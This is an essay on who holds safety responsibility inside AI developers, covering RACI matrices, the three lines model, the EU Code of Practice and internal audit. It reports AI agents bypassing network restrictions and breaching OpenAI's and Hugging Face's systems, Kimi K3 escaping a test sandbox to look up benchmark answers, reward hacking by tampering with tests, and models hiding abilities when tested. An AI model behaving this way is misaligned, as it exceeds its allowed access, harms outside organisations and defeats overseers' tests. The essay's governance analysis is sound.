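# Who is responsible for safety inside an AI developer: decisions, job roles and the gaps between them

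## How an AI developer is organised and where safety decisions arise

An AI developer is a company that builds AI models and makes them available to others. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build general-purpose models that can write text, produce code, analyse images and do many other tasks. This work requires researchers and also people who run computing clusters, design products, sign up customers, draft contracts and deal with governments. Many of these people make choices that affect how much harm the finished system can do, and some of those choices don't look like safety decisions at the time.

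Outsiders can see only part of how an AI developer is organised. In *Anthropic*, an organisation chart for the news site The Information, Palazzolo (2026) identified 64 people with power at a company of around 3,000. The jobs site TrueUp counted 406 vacancies at Anthropic, with 36% in software engineering, 12% in sales and 6% in research. This suggests that researchers are a minority, although vacancies are a poor guide to who already works there. Job titles are also a poor guide to who does what. Some developers call both researchers and engineers "member of technical staff", and work that one company gives to a "trust and safety" team may be done by product or policy staff at another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, found that the public and policymakers know little about how companies build, safeguard and test most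 advanced models. They know least about the systems that companies use only internally.

### One model from plan to monitoring

Suppose a company wants a new model to power a chatbot and a coding assistant. Work starts with a plan, usually from executives, research leads and product managers (the people who decide what a product should do and when it launches). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) treats planning as the first of five steps in managing risk, followed by identifying risks, analysing them, judging whether they are acceptable and reducing them. During planning, somebody should write down what the system is for, who will probably use it and how much risk the company will accept, so that testers can later compare their results with it.

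Next, engineers, researchers and often outside contractors collect and clean an enormous amount of data. They remove duplicates and harmful material, and may also remove text that contains dangerous knowledge. Lawyers advise on copyright and privacy. How aggressively to filter is a safety decision, although people can easily mistake it for one about data quality.

The company then trains the model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from the data, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers choose the design and monitor the results. Infrastructure engineers keep the machines running, and security engineers control who can access the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In post-training, researchers refine the model, for example by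 rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Their choice of what to reward affects how the model responds to dangerous requests.

Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results look right. Some researchers measure what the model can do, including dangerous capabilities such as helping with cyberattacks. Others, known as red-teamers, try to make the model misbehave. These testers choose which tests to run and how hard to push, so a reassuring result may mean that the model is safe or that they stopped before finding a problem.

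Software engineers and product managers build models into products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, the system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. The engineers and managers decide whether the system can browse the web or run code, and which filters to put between the model and the user.

The company's staff may start using the model before any customer does. This is called internal deployment, and it can involve giving the model access to company code and computers. Managers and security engineers set those permissions, and few outsiders can check them.

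Nearly everyone else becomes involved when the company releases the model to customers. Executives approve the launch, sales staff bring in business customers, and policy and legal staff write the usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model. The company may also decide at this stage to publish the model's weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall them.

After release, operations and safety staff watch for misuse and failures, support staff hear complaints, and engineers update the system. These updates often involve more fine-tuning, so a new version of the model goes back through earlier stages while people are still using the current one.

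### Who decides, who answers and who can stop

People at each of these stages have opinions about safety, but far fewer have the authority to act on them. A few terms help to distinguish having an opinion from having that authority.

A **decision right** is the authority to settle a question rather than just advise on it. A surgeon can recommend an operation, but the patient has the decision right. Similarly, a researcher who writes a memo raising concerns about a launch is giving advice, however good the memo is.

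The **responsible** person does the work, and the **accountable** person answers for the result and has the final say. People often use the two words interchangeably, so "the safety team is responsible for safety" may mean that the team runs the tests or that it can overrule a launch. Companies have formal tools for separating these meanings, such as the RACI matrix, a table that sets out each role's part in each task.

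**Stop authority** is the power to halt a training run, a test, a release or a running system. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Toyota's car factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line and nobody may punish them for it. A worker who could only ask a supervisor to stop the line would have much less power.

A **handoff** is the point at which work, information or a decision passes from one role to another. When a day nurse takes over patients from a night nurse, anything the night nurse forgets to mention is lost. At an AI developer, a handoff happens when testers pass results to a product team, for example, or when sales staff pass a customer's plans to the people who set the usage policy.

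**Escalation** means passing a concern to someone with more authority, by a set route and within a set time. For example, a teacher who fears a pupil is in danger tells the school's child-protection lead the same day, and the lead decides whether to call the authorities. Without a set route and deadline, a concern can sit in someone's inbox while everyone involved believes they have raised it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that building, checking and stopping are separate powers, and that in AI different parties hold these powers, with no structure connecting them. They also distinguish technical control, which is whether anyone can in fact stop the system, from institutional control, which is whether an identifiable person has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. The distinction is useful because a company that describes only its shutdown tools hasn't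 shown that it has institutional control. It could have a working off switch and still lack that control, for example if the engineer operating the switch needs permission from a vice-president who can't be reached. The paper argues for how companies ought to be arranged and doesn't measure how often such failures occur.

### The problem of many hands

Dividing up the work makes it harder to say who is responsible for a bad result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named this the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Because many officials contribute to a government policy in many ways, it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it.

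Suppose an AI developer's chatbot gives someone working instructions for a poison. Four employees contributed to the failure, and each can defend their own decision and point to somebody else's. A data engineer left the relevant papers in the training data because a stricter filter would have removed a lot of harmless chemistry. A tester tried only short conversations, but the model gives the instructions only in long ones. A product manager then allowed longer conversations to please customers, and an executive approved the launch based on a summary that mentioned none of this.

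*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) criticises both blaming individuals and blaming only the organisation. Blaming individuals tends to punish people who could not have prevented the outcome, or lets a leader "take responsibility" without facing consequences. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever they did. Both approaches weaken the incentive to take care, because people have little reason to do so when blame does not depend on their conduct.

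Thompson still thinks individual responsibility goes further than people usually assume. Under his test, a person is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because it would equally excuse everyone else who might have done it, leaving nobody responsible. Ignorance doesn't always excuse either. An executive who did not foresee a particular mistake can still be responsible if he or she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when staff have strong reasons to finish quickly. By this reasoning, the executive in the poison case has a weak defence if the launch schedule left the testers two days.

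Even so, the test does not always work. Thompson argues that the harm from a large disaster can exceed the sum of everyone's individual faults, because part of the cause lies in how the organisation was structured. He therefore asks who had the job of fixing that structure. He proposes that companies appoint overseers to monitor how work is divided and to make or recommend changes, so that if a known defect persists, everyone knows whom to blame. He admits that this adds to the number of people involved, though their duties are more precise. Overseers also need both independence and inside knowledge, but they get much of that knowledge from friendly colleagues, whom they may then be slow to criticise.

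*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* separates two versions of the problem. In the backward-looking version, which is Thompson's, something has gone wrong and nobody can find the responsible person. In the forward-looking version, a group needs to act together to get something done. The forward-looking version is more useful inside a company because there is still time to act. *No One to Blame* (2026) sorts the conditions that defeat accountability for AI into nine categories, including many hands within a single organisation, the opacity of AI systems, and the difficulty of tracing an outcome back to its causes. If that is right, clear job descriptions will solve only part of the problem.

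### Risks without an owner

A risk owner is the person accountable for keeping a particular risk within agreed limits. A risk can lack an owner in two different ways.

Sometimes nobody has thought to assign responsibility for safety. For example, an employee sets up an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, to run every night. The employee later changes jobs, and the agent keeps running. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations found agents running that nobody had approved, while only one in five had a process for retiring agents. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the figures are rough at best, but it is plausible that agents are left running in this way.

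In other cases, people in two different roles each believe that the other is responsible. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study that included interviews with product managers, found that some, usually at larger, more specialised organisations, did nothing about responsible AI because they assumed other teams were dealing with it. One of them, Peter, described the layers of bureaucracy before a launch and said: "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". The same study notes that earlier research often treats product managers as key decision-makers on how AI goes into products, so Peter's colleagues may well be relying on him. The interviews document only his side, and they can't show how common it is for both sides to rely on each other.

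A company can find unassigned risks by listing its risks and looking for any without a named owner. It is harder to spot a risk that each team assumes another is handling, because anyone who asks will get a confident answer, such as "the safety team handles that". The gap becomes clear only when someone asks the safety team the same question. This kind of gap may also be more dangerous, since people who notice that a risk has no owner might at least worry about it.

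### Frontier safety policies

A frontier safety policy is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and a company piloted the first policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's review, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

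Most of these policies work in roughly the same way. The company describes a route to severe harm, such as a model helping a novice to make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that route becomes a serious concern, and tests whether its models reach it. If a model does, the company must add protections against theft of the weights and misuse by customers. OpenAI's policy, for example, has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before the company deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if the company does not plan to release it.

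The twelve policies differ on what happens if the safeguards aren't good enough. METR's review found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's policy had neither. A halting condition has no effect until someone with stop authority applies it, so a reader of one of these policies should look for who judges that the condition has been met.

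The policies began as voluntary promises, and some now have legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework of this kind. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Under the California law, developers still write most of the rules they must follow. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims.

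### Why release is the last decision

Much public argument about AI safety concerns whether to release a model to staff, selected customers or everyone. By then the company has already made most of the choices that determine the risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, though that number is a guess because nobody seems to have counted. The earlier decisions they list include which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. An executive who learns just before release that the training data contained dangerous information can delay the launch or add a filter, but removing that information at its source could mean repeating months of training.

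Harm can also occur before a developer has a release to approve. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that should have stayed separate, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and parts of those of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this account from a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched roughly 141,000 of its own test transcripts and eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Even the strictest launch review would have come too late for Hugging Face. The people who could have made a difference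 were those who set the test environment's network permissions and whoever was in a position to investigate the traffic in May.

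## Methods for assigning responsibility

The people who could have investigated the strange traffic at OpenAI in May needed to know that it was their job. Companies in other industries have several methods for assigning responsibility in advance, and AI developers can borrow them. A RACI matrix assigns individual tasks to roles. The three lines model divides responsibility among whole departments, and developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice commit to a similar division. Internal audit checks whether these arrangements work.

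### The RACI matrix

A RACI matrix has tasks down the side, roles along the top and letters in the cells. R marks the roles responsible for a task and A marks those accountable for it. Several people can share R. The Project Management Institute's *Stakeholder Management and RACI* (2026) uses C (consulted) for people whose views the team seeks before it finishes the work, and I (informed) for people who hear about it afterwards. Some companies add other letters, such as V for someone who verifies the work and S for someone who signs it off.

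The central rule is that every task has exactly one accountable role. If a task has none, each person can assume somebody else is dealing with it. If two people are accountable, they may give contradictory orders or each wait for the other.

### A worked example: switching off a safeguard

Suppose an AI developer's model has a filter that blocks requests for code to break into computers. A firm that tests other companies' computer security asks the developer to switch the filter off for its account. The request is reasonable because the firm's staff write that kind of code for a living, but the same access would be very useful to a criminal who posed as the firm or stole one of its passwords.

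The developer has five tasks: vet the customer, configure the model, approve the exception, monitor use and, if necessary, revoke access. A manager divides them among six roles:

| Task | Sales | Policy and legal | Product | Security engineering | Research | Executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vet the customer | R | A | I | C | – | – |
| Configure the model | – | I | A | R | C | – |
| Approve the exception | I | R | C | C | C | A |
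| Monitor use | I | C | I | R | C | I |
| Revoke access | C | A | A | R | – | I |

The rows for vetting, configuration and approval are fine. Sales staff collect the firm's documents and references, and the head of policy decides whether they are good enough. Security engineers switch off the filter, and the product manager is accountable for it being the right filter on the right account. Policy staff write up the case for an exception, and an executive decides whether to grant it.

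No role is accountable for monitoring. Security engineers read the alerts, but nobody answers for whether they read them often enough or know what to look for. The gap is easy to miss because all six roles have a letter in the monitoring row.

The product manager and the head of policy are both accountable for revoking a customer's access. Both have the authority to do it, but each can reasonably leave the decision to the other. Suppose an engineer notices at 3 a.m. that somebody is using a customer's account to write code for attacking a hospital. The engineer calls the product manager, who thinks the head of policy should decide because the customer has broken the usage policy, while the head of policy thinks it is up to the product manager because a paying customer would lose service. Sales is marked C (consulted) in the same row, so the engineer is also supposed to ask the account manager's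 opinion before cutting the customer off.

To repair the matrix, the manager checks that every row has an R and exactly one A. The University of Essex's *Responsibility matrix*, a guide to building these tables, adds that everyone involved should discuss and agree on the result before work starts. Agreement may be the hard part. When two departments both claim the accountable role, or both avoid it, the Project Management Institute advises that a senior sponsor will usually have to choose between them. Here the executive chooses, and two rows change:

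| Task | Sales | Policy and legal | Product | Security engineering | Research | Executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | I | C | I | A/R | C | I |
| Revoke access | I | A | I | R | – | I |

The head of security engineering is now responsible for monitoring, and the head of policy alone is responsible for revocation. Sales and product staff learn of a revocation afterwards. The executive could reasonably have given revocation to security engineering as well, which would avoid a late-night phone call, but engineers may know less about what the contract and the usage policy allow.

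The developer might also want an AI agent to read the logs. Under the Project Management Institute's guidance, an agent can be responsible (R) for limited work such as flagging suspicious requests, but never accountable (A). The developer should name the person who will deal with the agent's mistakes before it starts using the agent. Otherwise everyone will assume the AI team is handling them.

### What a correct matrix can miss

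The repaired matrix follows the rule but could still fail on the same night. It makes the head of policy accountable for revocation but doesn't show whether she can see the logs, whether anyone can reach her at 3 a.m., or whether a sales director can overrule her. She will be blamed if the decision comes late, even though she may not have been able to make it sooner.

The developer can fix some of this by writing down decision rights in ordinary sentences, such as "The engineer on duty may suspend this account for 24 hours without asking anyone, and must send the logs to the head of policy within an hour." A rule like this would probably prevent more harm than marking someone "A" for accountable in a chart. The Project Management Institute similarly recommends deciding in advance when to pause or override an AI agent. It also warns that a person can approve work because a summary looks complete,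 which satisfies accountability on paper but doesn't prevent the next mistake.

A team such as security engineering may contain dozens of people, so the company still has to name one of them for each shift. An executive also can't consider a thousand exceptions as carefully as one. For a similar problem with legal review, the Project Management Institute suggests sorting cases by risk and giving routine ones a lighter check. That seems sensible, although whoever sorts the cases then has a lot of power over which ones the executive sees.

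### The three lines model

A RACI matrix covers only work that people already know about. If nobody had listed "revoke access" as a task, the matrix would still have looked complete. The three lines model deals with this by giving some departments the job of checking on others. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published a standard version in 2013, and it became the most common benchmark for dividing up risk work, as Arndorfer and Minto explain in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (2015).

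Jonas Schuett has worked out which teams at an AI developer would belong in each line of defense. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) names him as one of the first people to argue for internal audit at these companies.

The **first line** consists of the researchers and product developers, who have to manage the risk their work creates. At a smaller AI developer, responsibility starts with the lead researcher on each project. At a big technology company, it starts with the manager of each AI product. In both cases it passes up through middle managers to an executive such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. It is usually better for one executive to hold it than two, for the same reason that each task in a RACI matrix needs only one accountable person.

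The **second line** supplies expertise to the researchers and product developers and challenges their decisions. It contains the risk management team, under a chief risk officer, and usually the legal and compliance team. Lawyers are in the second line if they only give opinions on whether a product complies with the law, but in the first if they are responsible for making it comply.

The **third line** is internal audit, which checks everyone else's work and reports to the board. Most board members are part-time and depend on executives for information about the company, so they need somebody inside it who does not answer to those executives.

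Schuett is wary of putting technical safety, ethics and policy teams in the second line, where an outsider would probably expect to find the safety team, because in practice these teams rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management. If he is right, it may be wrong to assume that a company's safety team handles risk management, even when that team is large and capable.

Ben Robinson and James Ginns also recommend the three lines in *Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies*. They want a central risk team under a chief risk officer, and suggest that governments could require such arrangements. Few developers describe anything so complete in their published documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave twelve companies a median score of 20% for risk governance, which includes naming risk owners.

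### The banks that had three lines

Banks had risk managers, compliance officers and internal auditors before the 2008 financial crisis, but these roles did not prevent it. *Changing banking for good* (2013), the report of the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, concluded that the "three lines of defence" system had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that the system had blurred responsibilities, that much of it had become box-ticking, and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making the money.

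Arndorfer and Minto describe how this happened at two banks. At UBS, traders built up a huge position in American mortgages. Senior managers received such watered-down reports that they could no longer see how exposed the bank was. Internal auditors found weaknesses in the trading desk's controls but took months to finish their report. At Société Générale, the trader Jérôme Kerviel hid unauthorised bets for more than a year. Staff in the back office and risk control asked him about irregularities several times, but he lied and none of them pressed him hard enough.

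Pay is part of the explanation. Banks rewarded traders for profits far more than for staying within limits, and risk staff earned less and had less experience than the traders they were supposed to challenge. Risk staff also dealt with senior managers every day and with the board much less often, so they could gradually adopt the risk-takers' views. An AI developer could easily have the same problem, because someone who knows enough to tell a research lead that a dangerous-capability test was too weak could probably earn more running the research.

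Defenders of the model reply, with some justification, that these banks implemented it badly. At Société Générale, people asked the right questions, and at UBS the auditors looked in the right place. More senior risk staff and a deadline for audit reports might have made a difference. Many banks also adopted the model by name only after the crisis, so its record before 2008 partly reflects looser arrangements. The critics proposed changing the model rather than abolishing it. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards recommended that the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit get direct access to the board and much stronger protection for their independence. Arndorfer and Minto would add a fourth line of external auditors and regulators.

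This reply is only partly convincing. One can blame almost any failure on bad implementation, and there seem to be no good studies of whether the model reduces risk even when a company implements it well. The bank cases do show where problems are likely to arise. Risk staff mostly see what the research and product teams choose to show them, and they have a duty under the model to challenge a decision but no authority to stop it, so a chief risk officer at an AI developer could do everything the model requires and still be overruled every time.

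### Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places legal obligations on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice offers them a way to comply. Independent experts led the drafting of the Code's chapter on safety and security, which is available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations.

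The eighth of the chapter's ten commitments is about who is responsible for systemic risks, which are, roughly, large-scale harms specific to the most capable models. It has three parts, called measures. Measure 8.1 requires a company to define responsibilities at every level of the organisation, and divides them into four kinds:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
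| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks | A committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risks, such as the head of research or product, and the managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking risk management, including conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
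| Assurance | Giving the board or another independent body evidence on whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team and outside auditors as appropriate |

A company that follows the right-hand column is presumed to have met the Code's measure. It can also divide the work differently to suit its structure, and smaller companies have easier options, such as giving oversight to a single board member.

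The division is close to the three lines model with a board committee above it, but it is stricter about who may oversee risk assessment. The executive in charge of support and monitoring, which includes risk assessments, must not also run research or product development. A developer whose dangerous-capability testers ultimately report to the head of research therefore does not seem to qualify for the presumption, and would have to show in some other way that its arrangements are suitable.

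Ownership of a risk goes to the executives who can change the training data, add staff to a test or delay a product, even though they also have the most to gain from a launch. A separate head of safety who owned the risk but could do none of those things would be in the same position as the head of policy who can't see the logs.

Measure 8.2 deals with that problem more directly than anything in the RACI matrix or the three lines model. It requires a company's management to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1. These resources include people, money, computing power and access to information. Testers without enough computing power may have to run a shorter or weaker test.

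Measure 8.3 asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture and gives seven examples of what one looks like:

- Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- People can challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Pay and other incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the staff who assess risks have enough independence to do so without bias.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff understand the framework, know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing it.
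- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year.
- The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

Some of these would be much easier to check than others. A regulator could ask for the survey results, but almost any chief executive could claim to have set the right tone.

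Much of Commitment 8 depends on how a company interprets "appropriate", which applies to the resources, the amount of outside assurance and the measures for promoting a healthy culture. Elsewhere, the chapter requires a company to judge whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before putting it on the market, but Commitment 8 doesn't assign stop authority to any of its four kinds of responsibility. A chief risk officer could therefore have plenty of staff, data and computing power and still only be able to give advice.

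### Internal audit

Commitment 8 calls for assurance without detailing how to provide it. Gomez and colleagues try to fill that gap by adapting internal audit, which is standard at listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Outside groups already test particular models for AI developers, and some developers hold security certificates. But they found little evidence that anyone independently checks how a whole company governs itself or whether it follows its own frontier safety policy.

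The proposal has auditors work at three levels. A **model-level** audit examines the model's behaviour, including whether dangerous-capability tests reflect what it can do and whether filters block what they should. For the security firm in the earlier example, auditors would check what the model can do with the filter off. A **system-level** audit examines the controls around the model, such as access permissions, logs and incident response. Auditors would check that the filter is off for that one customer and that alerts reach the engineers. A **governance-level** audit examines whether the right people make decisions with the right information. Auditors would ask which executive approved the exception and what they had read beforehand.

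Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a launch and go out of date quickly as people find new ways round the safeguards. Governance-level audits rely mostly on interviews and documents, so they are cheaper, and their findings last longer because companies don't often change who decides what. But they can miss unsafe practices at a company with excellent paperwork. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it left known security holes unpatched, and attackers got in through them. A company can combine audits at all three levels to catch such failures, but this costs the most.

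Auditors in most industries expect to see whatever they ask for. An AI developer has good reason to hesitate, because every additional person with access to a model's weights could leak them. Organisation charts and board minutes are fairly safe to share, but they record how the company is supposed to work. Auditors need interviews and incident records to find out how it actually works, and logs, code and sometimes the model itself to check technical controls.

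Developers can compromise by giving outside reviewers limited access. OpenAI let Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, see the internal reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, with limits on how much it could see and for how long. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. This protects secrets but requires the reviewer to trust the answers. Gomez and colleagues think auditors who can't get technical access should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

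Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year. AI developers have released major models about every 110 days, so an annual audit of a model could be two or three releases out of date before the next audit. Rapid growth also creates new teams that no auditor has examined. Anthropic, for example, doubled its staff to 1,300 by 2025.

More frequent audits take time from the engineers and safety staff who are supposed to reduce the risks. The paper suggests keeping annual audits for governance, re-auditing models after incidents or jumps in capability, and automating checks of things such as access permissions. An urgent one-off review takes six to eight weeks, which is up to half the gap between releases. Automated checks are faster, but somebody then has to audit the checking software.

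**Independence.** In-house auditors know the company and can work inside its security systems, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. Some may also be former safety staff checking controls they helped to design, unless the company makes them wait before auditing their old team. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may be selling the developer other services, and sensitive data has to leave the company for it to do the audit. Gomez and colleagues favour combining the two, with a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists and decides what each may see. The British bank Monzo went from fully outsourced audit in 2018 to a mostly in-house team by 2024, so a developer can change its arrangement later.

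This design is based on other industries, and nobody yet knows how well it would work at an AI developer. It would at least let auditors test whether an accountable person has the information and power to act. For example, they could stage a misuse of the security firm's account at 3 a.m. and time how long the head of policy takes to see the logs and an engineer takes to cut off access. If the response takes nine hours, the auditors can tell the board, but they can't make the company change its arrangements.

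## Researchers: decisions in training and testing

Researchers choose what a model learns from, which behaviour earns rewards and which dangers to look for. They have usually made these choices before auditors examine the model. Few of the choices go to an executive for approval, and an executive asked to approve them would often know too little to disagree.

### Choices during training

Researchers start by deciding which data to include. They can read samples, run a filter over the rest and train small models to estimate how much the filter will reduce the model's ability. They still know only roughly what they have removed, because nobody can read that much text. The lead researcher usually reviews the choice. Later teams can train the model to refuse questions on a subject or put a filter in front of it, but neither reliably removes what the model has already learned.

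In post-training, researchers choose tasks and rewards. Much of this work is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task in a simulated workspace (an "environment"), a scoring rule grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the task is to fix a program and the rule gives full marks when the program passes its tests, the model can get full marks by repairing the program or by tampering with the tests. If it tampers with the tests often enough, training will teach it to cheat.

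The researcher who wrote the rule is best placed to notice this if he or she reads some of the attempts. That gets harder as the number of tasks grows. The Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3.1 Pro model across hundreds of subject areas, according to the launch post on its Kimi website, and built a shared platform for checking the quality of environments. At that scale, a colleague can review the checking process but probably not every rule. A product manager who later finds that the model sometimes cheats will struggle to tell which rule led to the cheating.

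Researchers also decide whether to continue a run when the model does something worrying. They see the graphs and transcripts before anyone else, and they may get automated alerts. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, for example, covers automated monitoring during training and testing. A research lead will normally want a say, since a halted run leaves expensive chips idle. But a mistaken pause is usually much easier to put right than a mistaken decision to carry on. Developers save copies of a model at intervals, so they can stop, investigate and resume from an earlier copy. They can't undo anything the model has done outside the company, such as the intrusion at Hugging Face.

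### The hacking material that Moonshot removed

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data and reinforcement-learning environments but kept general coding, as ChinaTechNews reported in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, so it could not rely on blocking hackers' accounts. It also could not count on the model to refuse their requests. British and American government testers found that the safeguards of the previous model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

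Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test of whether models could exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| V4.1-Flash, an open model from the rival developer DeepSeek | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

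The removal raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. It also put K3.1 Pro just below DeepSeek's model instead of just above it, which fits Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models can do. But it prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, probably because a model that gets better at finding and fixing bugs also gets better at exploiting them. K3.1 Pro is also K3 with further training, so it presumably kept whatever hacking ability K3 already had.

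Only the people who controlled the training data and environments could make this trade, and only before training finished. An executive could have ordered a model that was worse at hacking, but would have needed researchers to work out what to remove and what else the model might get worse at. Sales and product staff could not have made the same trade later, because restrictions on Moonshot's own service don't affect downloaded copies. Constantin attributes the decision to the company as a whole, so her account doesn't show whether a researcher or an executive had the authority to make it.

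Even fewer people could see how much the cuts had lowered the score. Moonshot knew because it had also trained a version without them, which scored 90.5%. Had it trained only the released version, its staff would have seen the score rise from 33% to 81% and couldn't have told whether the cuts had any effect. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that nobody outside the company could check the figures until it published the weights. Even with those weights, outsiders can test only the released model, not the version without the cuts.

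The decision also disadvantages some people who had no part in it. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations find weaknesses in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A hospital with such a system and a criminal trying to break into it now both have a slightly less capable assistant. Whether that is a good result depends on which of them would have made more use of the missing ability, which a hacking test doesn't measure. The change isn't permanent either, because anyone with the weights, suitable data and enough computing power can try to train the ability back in.

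### Choices during testing

A frontier safety policy names broad dangers, such as cyberattacks, and researchers turn them into specific tests. They know which possibilities they left out because they lacked time or a good method. Risk staff or outside testers can ask about these omissions if they see the full plan, but an executive who reads a page of reassuring results may not notice that a test is missing. Omissions in tests of safeguards can also go unnoticed. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that one of its classifiers (filters that detect dangerous content) had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A developer can run a missing test after release, but by then customers have the model and it may already have caused harm.

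Researchers then decide how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities, which they call elicitation. A model with good tools, careful instructions and fifty attempts will usually do better than the same model with one attempt and no tools. The result also depends on how testers combine the attempts. In a simulated attack on a company network, the government testers found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. An average is a fair way to compare models, but an attacker who can keep trying cares more about the best attempt.

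A score can also be too high or too low for reasons visible only in the transcripts. Constantin notes that in August, Kimi K3 escaped from a closed test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. A model might also hide an ability or behave better because it recognises a test. Anthropic lists both possibilities as limitations of its August assessment. A colleague who repeats the test with a larger budget could catch some of these problems, but only if somebody suspects the first result and there is time before the launch.

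Finally, researchers write up the findings. Executives, regulators and the public rarely read transcripts, so what they learn depends on what the researchers put in the summary, which uncertainties they mention and which side of a threshold they say the company is on.

### How Anthropic worded its August risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports that estimate how dangerous its models are. One danger is that AI could speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep up. The company's frontier safety policy has a threshold for this, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. Anthropic revised the threshold after publishing its previous report in February.

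In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

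In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold when it wrote the report, so the public version of the report understated how far AI might be speeding up the research.

The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two and the company suspected the true figure was lower still. The omission mattered because the policy applied at two. An executive who read the private version would have learned that the company might already have reached that threshold, but a legislator with only the public version would have thought it was still some way off.

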